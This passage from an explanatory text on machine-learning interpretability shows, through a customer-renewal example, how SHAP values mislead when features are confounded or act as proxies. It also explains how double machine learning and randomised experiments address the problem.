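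| Discount | Negative | Small, positive |
| Advertising | Positive | None |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive |

Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often. Sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. The company has no record of how much each customer needs the product, so need is a hidden confounder. A finance department that only wants to forecast revenue can ignore this, since customers who report bugs do renew more often. But a manager who used the SHAP values to decide what to change would wrongly conclude that adding bugs and cancelling discounts would increase renewals.

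Advertising has a different problem, because the company recorded everything that influences its advertising. The company advertises more to frequent users and to customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups tend to renew. Training favored simple solutions, so the model used advertising as a summary of usage and recent upgrades. SHAP's attribution for the economy is correct because the economy is unrelated to the other features and shares no hidden cause with renewal.

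Dillon and colleagues corrected the result for advertising with double machine learning. This method predicts both advertising and renewal from the other features, then checks whether the unpredicted parts of the two are related. It correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. It still estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because it can't adjust for a need that nobody recorded. In such cases, the developers recommend running a randomised experiment, for instance by offering discounts to randomly chosen customers, or looking for situations in which something close to chance decided who got a discount.
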